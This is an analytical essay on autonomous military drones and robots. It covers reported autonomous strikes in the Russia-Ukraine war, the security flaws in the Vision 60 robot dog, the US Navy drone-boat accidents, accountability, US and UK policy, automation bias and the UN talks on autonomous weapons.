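A ground robot that loses its link to the operator may be stranded in a crater or on an exposed road. The robotaxis in Wuhan apparently stopped for the same reason and blocked traffic, but a stranded military robot is an easy target and may have a wounded soldier on board, so stopping is often the worst response. Ukrainian developers are working on robots that can continue or return by themselves. Bidochko lists this as a current priority, which suggests most robots can't yet do it reliably. An armed robot that loses its link should at least stop firing, because nobody can see what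 is in front of the gun.

Many attack drones are instead designed to finish the attack after losing their signal. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026) relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He describes a target lock, in which a person marks a target in the camera picture and the drone's software keeps steering towards it, even without a signal. One reason for this design is jamming, and another is that a drone using Starlink can lose its connection to the satellites when it dives steeply at its target.

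The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a module that adds a target lock to various drones. Zhluktenko's account is good evidence that soldiers use such systems and find them helpful. Determining how safe they are would require independent tests of how often the lock slips from the marked vehicle to the one beside it.

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route by themselves, and detonated when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the type of target in advance, but the software determined when a drone had found one. This puts the operation between the third and fourth rows of the table.

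### Does a person approve each strike?

In most Ukrainian attacks, a person still appears to choose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage, after an operator has picked the target. The head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That figure is an informed guess, and in a war this size 1% could still be a lot of weapons.

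Accounts of the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, show how hard it is to check whether a drone finds its own targets. Zhluktenko lists the Hornet among the drones with a target lock, which implies that a person marks the target. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who told the BBC that Hornets can identify and track targets by themselves once Ukraine has launched them towards a designated area. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-information company, said Ukraine can send hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles (160 km) away and let AI direct them onto any Russian targets they find.

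Both accounts may be correct. The Hornet could have two modes, or it could find a vehicle and then wait for an operator to approve the attack over Starlink. It is unclear from Brown's description whether anyone approves each strike, which is the difference between the third level and the fourth.

Assurances that an operator remains in charge can be just as unclear. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that operators will stay necessary for years, but he also describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. He warns that an error during a 200 km flight could make the drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians. A constant heading error of 1 degree would put it about 3.5 km off course (200 km × tan 1°), possibly over a different village. Zhluktenko says some drones correct their position by comparing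 camera pictures with stored satellite maps, which would reduce the error.

A person's decision to strike also gets out of date. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in 10 seconds, and little is likely to change in that time. At that speed, a 200 km flight takes almost two hours, and by then the military trucks in a car park may have left and a school bus may have arrived.

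Software that looks for a type of target can also do much worse in one place than in another. Suppose an area contains 20 military trucks and 400 civilian ones. The software recognises 95% of the military trucks and mistakes 3% of the civilian ones for military. It then selects

20 × 0.95 = 19 military trucks and 400 × 0.03 = 12 civilian trucks,

so 39% of its targets are civilian. On a road that only the army uses, the same software would make none of these mistakes. An advertised accuracy of 95% therefore reveals little about the danger to civilians.

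### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public claim that a drone selected its own target concerns a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts concluded that people programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that its software would then choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

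| Evidence | What it supports | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Ukrainian investigators |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could navigate by landmarks | Ukrainian officials |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run recognition software | Times reporters photographed two; Nvidia identified them |
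| Code naming the kinds of target | The drone could select a target | Ukrainian officials |

Only the code directly supports the claim that the drone selected targets, and outsiders can't verify it. The missing antenna is weaker evidence, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need one either. The two wrecks that reporters examined came from other drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

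Kramer writes that the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the immediate cause of the deaths may have been bad navigation. Even if the officials are right about the software, the deaths don't show that it selected people as targets. The people who launched the drone had still aimed a weapon at a civilian site.

Nvidia says that it doesn't sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. It costs a few hundred dollars and is meant for students and start-ups, among others, so export controls are unlikely to keep it out of weapons.

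*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reaches a similar conclusion about a different Russian drone, the V2U. CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, because the V2Us that Ukraine recovered had a powerful computer but no parts for communicating with an operator. CSIS also read Russian policy documents, followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, so the study gives a much broader view of Russian drone development than any single news report. But its summary attributes the finding about the V2U's components to Ukrainian technical analysis, so it isn't fully independent of the Ukrainian account. Kateryna Bondar, the expert quoted in Kramer's article as calling the Nvidia module "the best proof" of Russian experiments, also works at CSIS.

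The public information from Russia is mostly about plans. A draft strategy sets a target of about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, and President Putin has called for Russian-made AI in military command systems. Neither is evidence of how a particular drone worked, and Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reports no Russian response to the claims about Zaporizhzhia.

### Ukraine's own tests, and swarms

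Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August 2026. An admission by a former minister is stronger evidence than a rival's accusation, although Fedorov may have wanted to advertise Ukrainian technology.

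An older claim is harder to assess. Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure, says that Ukraine once used ten drones in a "Terminator mode" to kill Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video. If so, someone must have established the deaths another way, perhaps with a second drone overhead. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed, which is appropriate because the story is two years old and comes from someone in the weapons business.

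A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with each other, whether or not they choose their own targets. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided together when to strike. People had probably already chosen the position, in which case the drones decided only the timing. Three drones are also far fewer than "swarm" suggests. CSIS describes V2Us that appear to coordinate by recognising markings on each other. This method needs no radio link that an enemy could jam.

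### A robot dog that accepted strangers' commands

The most specific public evidence of security flaws concerns the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics markets to armed forces and other customers. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) lists three flaws in version 0.27.2. The most serious, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, was that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption and no check on who was sending commands. An attacker could therefore pose as the tablet and take full control. The robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and mobile networks. The other two flaws were unprotected sockets on the robot's body and login details stored in its app.

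Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more in version 5.5.0 of the app.

| Flaw, July 2026 | What an attacker on the robot's network could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Watch the cameras, move the robot, and use its stop and emergency-stop commands | 8.7 |
| Poor control of sessions | Join during a legitimate session, watch the video and partly control the robot unnoticed | 7.7 |
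| Unprotected messages | Disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control | 8.7 |

The first and third flaws cause opposite problems with stopping. An intruder who can send a stop command can end a patrol at any time, while one who locks out the operator can probably keep the robot moving, because the operator's remote stop command may no longer arrive. A stop button on the robot's body would not depend on the network, but someone would have to get close to the compromised robot to press it.

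Neither advisory lists a reported solution. As of late August, the official record of the missing-login flaw had not changed since its publication on 27 July 2026. Ghost Robotics may have fixed the flaws without announcing it. The repeated lack of basic checks suggests a design weakness, though INCIBE doesn't establish whether version 5.5.0 still had the flaws from the first advisory.

INCIBE lists no exploitation of the six flaws and doesn't name any customers. A military unit might run different software or connect the robot through its own encrypted radio. The advisories therefore don't show that any armed force was exposed, but they give military buyers good reason to test the login and the stop command before accepting a delivery.

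### Drone boats that hit each other

Failures in military tests often become public only through leaks. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents involving US Navy drone boats, which are meant to navigate without a person steering them. In one of them, during a test off California that July, a boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Reuters had videos of the collision and checked them with two sources and against the landscape and the identification number on one boat, so there is little doubt that it happened. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the same footage and adds that the moving boat was travelling at high speed and rode up after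 hitting a wave.

The other accident, a few weeks earlier, could easily have killed someone. A BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the accident.

The causes are much less certain than the accidents. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software meant to direct them. But that person may have an interest in shifting blame from one company to another.

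The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, and Reuters reports no technical fix. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris wouldn't discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the testing as "competitive and iterative".

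Tests exist to find faults before a boat carries weapons, so accidents in a test don't show that a programme has failed. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly said that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do. The towing accident is harder to excuse, because a physical switch that disconnects the engine before anyone attaches a tow rope would protect the crew even if the software sent the wrong command.

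The US Navy is also attempting a harder task than Ukraine did. Ukraine's sea drones cost about $250,000 each and are mostly remote-controlled. The American boats can cost a few million dollars each, and the Navy wants them to move in swarms without human command. They would depend less on a radio link, but no operator would be there to notice if the boat ahead stopped.

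## Who is answerable for military robots?

In the earlier case, a drone was sent to attack military trucks in a distant car park, where a school bus had since arrived. Suppose an operator set the area and the type of target, and the drone's software picked the bus and hit it. At least four people or groups contributed to the deaths, and the state that employed them may owe compensation.

| Who | What they decided | Possible fault | Evidence an investigator needs |
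|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software recognises a truck | Concealed a known error | Training data, error reports |
| Tester | Whether the drone was ready for use | Never tested it near civilian vehicles | Test plans and results |
| Commander | Where and when to use it | Knew that buses stopped there, or failed to check | Orders, intelligence reports |
| Operator | The launch, the settings and any later approval | Entered the wrong area or ignored a warning | Mission file, record of the screen |
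| State | To buy and use the drone | Its forces broke the laws of war | Proof of who launched it and why the attack was unlawful |

A war crime normally requires intent or something close to it, so several small careless mistakes can kill children without making anyone a criminal. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing. But a drone can't commit a crime, so if the operator didn't commit one either, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Developers are even less likely to end up in court, because American courts often protect contractors who built equipment to the government's specifications. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces no matter who made the mistake, though a victim's family can rarely force it to pay.

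### When someone has altered the machine

Hacking makes it harder to determine who is answerable for a military robot's actions. The Vision 60 robot dog accepted orders from anyone who imitated its control tablet, so an intruder's command would probably look like the operator's in the robot's records. The intruder would be responsible for the attack, but the army might also be at fault if it used the robot after the flaw became public. A state could also falsely blame a hacker for its own mistake, and outsiders would find the claim hard to disprove.

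Attack drones usually destroy their own records when they explode. An army could preserve some of these records by storing a signed copy of the software version, the mission file and the operator's commands elsewhere before the attack. If a drone flies without a radio link, no record of what happened after launch would survive unless investigators recovered its memory.

Manufacturers can also alter a weapon through updates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents an intruder in the company's servers from using the company's access to do the same. But a developer who finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to switch the system off, and the government would then be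 responsible for the delay.

### What the laws of war already require

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to an attack whatever weapon is used. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, a rule called proportionality. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

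A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. No international body checks these reviews, and states rarely publish them.

None of these rules requires a person to approve each strike. They don't specify how long before an attack a commander may judge whether it is proportionate, or how large an area that judgement may cover. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it a challenge to comply with the law when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict and limit. The rules also don't specify when a software update changes a reviewed weapon enough to count as a new one.

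### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's central rule requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 text, like the 2012 original, doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each target, since the directive sets out how officials can authorise weapons that work without such approval.

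Other clauses make the phrase somewhat more specific. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request more input. That clause would not have prevented the strike on the bus, because the drone hit it in the intended car park within the planned time. A separate clause on risks to "non-targets" could have helped if reviewers had asked which other vehicles park there.

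Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
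|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle an operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank doesn't count as a target an operator has selected |
| Drone that can do either | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | Local defence against objects |
| Unarmed supply robot | No | Outside the directive |

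The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't remove the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, because those duties also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver doesn't mention.

Testing must be realistic and include enemies who adapt. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and supply chain tampering as causes of failure. It requires repeated cyber testing and protection against interference by "unauthorized parties". After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review only if the change makes it substantially different from what the officials approved. A working group can advise on borderline cases, but only when a senior representative of a service or agency asks.

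These requirements are sensible, and stricter than anything a maker of home robots has to meet. But the department judges its own compliance, which weakens them. The directive calls for auditable technology but doesn't specify what a weapon must record about each attack. It also aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without setting a number. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group but no major new limits on development.

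### Did the policy change in 2026?

In June 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. It is unconfirmed whether the department met it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. Tan argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

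According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the U.S. military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. In the new text, the military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about future systems.

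In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Soldiers under drone attack have good reason to want these weapons quickly, and the memo doesn't change the rules for using them. But many of these weapons are probably exempt from senior review because they count as local defence, so the legal review matters more for them than for other weapons.

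Britain's policy is similar in substance. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (Ministry of Defence, 2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits that someone sets in advance, so the phrase is about as flexible as the American one. The American directive is more useful to an investigator in one respect, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon.

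### Can one person supervise many weapons?

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone sends a target for approval every ten minutes. The operator then receives two requests a minute. If a careful check takes one minute, the operator has twice as much work as time. Ten-second checks would fill only a third of the operator's time, and the arrangement would seem to run smoothly.

Hurried checks catch fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, software flags 19 military trucks and 12 civilian ones. If a careful check catches 90% of the civilian trucks, the drones hit about one (12 × 0.1 = 1.2). If a hurried check catches 30%, they hit about eight (12 × 0.7 = 8.4). In both cases, an army could truthfully claim that a person approved every strike.

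The 90% and 30% are invented, but experiments support the concern. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually gave correct prompts. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Professional operators might do better, and the students were not choosing whom to attack.

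In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's identification signal also wasn't working. The battery's crew had the authority not to fire, but they had little time and no good independent information to help them decide.

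Training may help people avoid relying too much on AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could increase overreliance, though the participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

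One person can direct a large group if the task is only to move it. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams et al., 2023) reports the workload of commanders in field exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each commander gave orders to groups from a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. Body sensors indicated frequent overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders did not have to judge whether 100 separate targets were lawful.

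An operator therefore has real control only if they have enough time to check the software's conclusion, other information to check it against, and a way to stop the attack. A policy that specifies one operator for every 20 drones guarantees none of these. A limit on approvals per hour would be more useful.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The weapons covered by its protocols include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

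The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

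UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. The experts' mandate means that headlines describing the talks as a collapse are too harsh, but the instrument they develop could still be non-binding.

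The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has similar aims. They argue that existing law was written for human decisions, and that without a ban such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. Ukraine is testing weapons of this kind, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one.

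Those who favor relying on existing law answer that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The White House memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that America's competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it.

The disagreement depends heavily on whether anyone could detect a violation. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states adopted it before such weapons were in wide use, but violations of that ban are easier to detect. A doctor can recognise eyes burned by a laser, while a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether its software needed an operator's approval to attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore need rules on records as well as on behaviour. Courts applying existing law face the same problem,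 because they also need to know who or what chose the target.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for negotiations outside the consensus system. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997. Most countries joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several of Russia's neighbours announced their withdrawal in 2025.

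### Police robots

Directive 3000.09 does not bind the police, border guards or the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out. American police forces mostly set their own rules. In 2016, the Dallas police chief approved a plan to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead, and officers steered a robot carrying explosives to him. The chain of responsibility was short because people made every decision.

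San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy in November 2022 that would have let a few senior officers authorise deadly force by robot. It reversed its decision a week later after protests. The debate was public because a California law requires police forces to get approval from their local elected body for military-style equipment. Forces must also report each year on the equipment's use, its cost and any complaints. These reports can show how many robots a force owns, but they may not show whether strangers can take control of them.

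### What outsiders can inspect

Legislators can see the most, because American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and uses. Hegseth also plans a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate would have to confirm its commander, which would give legislators one person to question. A Senate bill would let a similar command run its own operational tests. That would weaken oversight if it replaced independent testing, because the people who want a weapon in service would also judge whether it works.

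Auditors can question the people who build the weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, but the staff shortage affects the whole department.

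Journalists and the public have access to much less information. They can read the 2023 directive, but the newest targeting doctrine available to them dates from 2018, even though the current version is unclassified. The directive doesn't require the department to publish its senior approvals, waivers or legal reviews.
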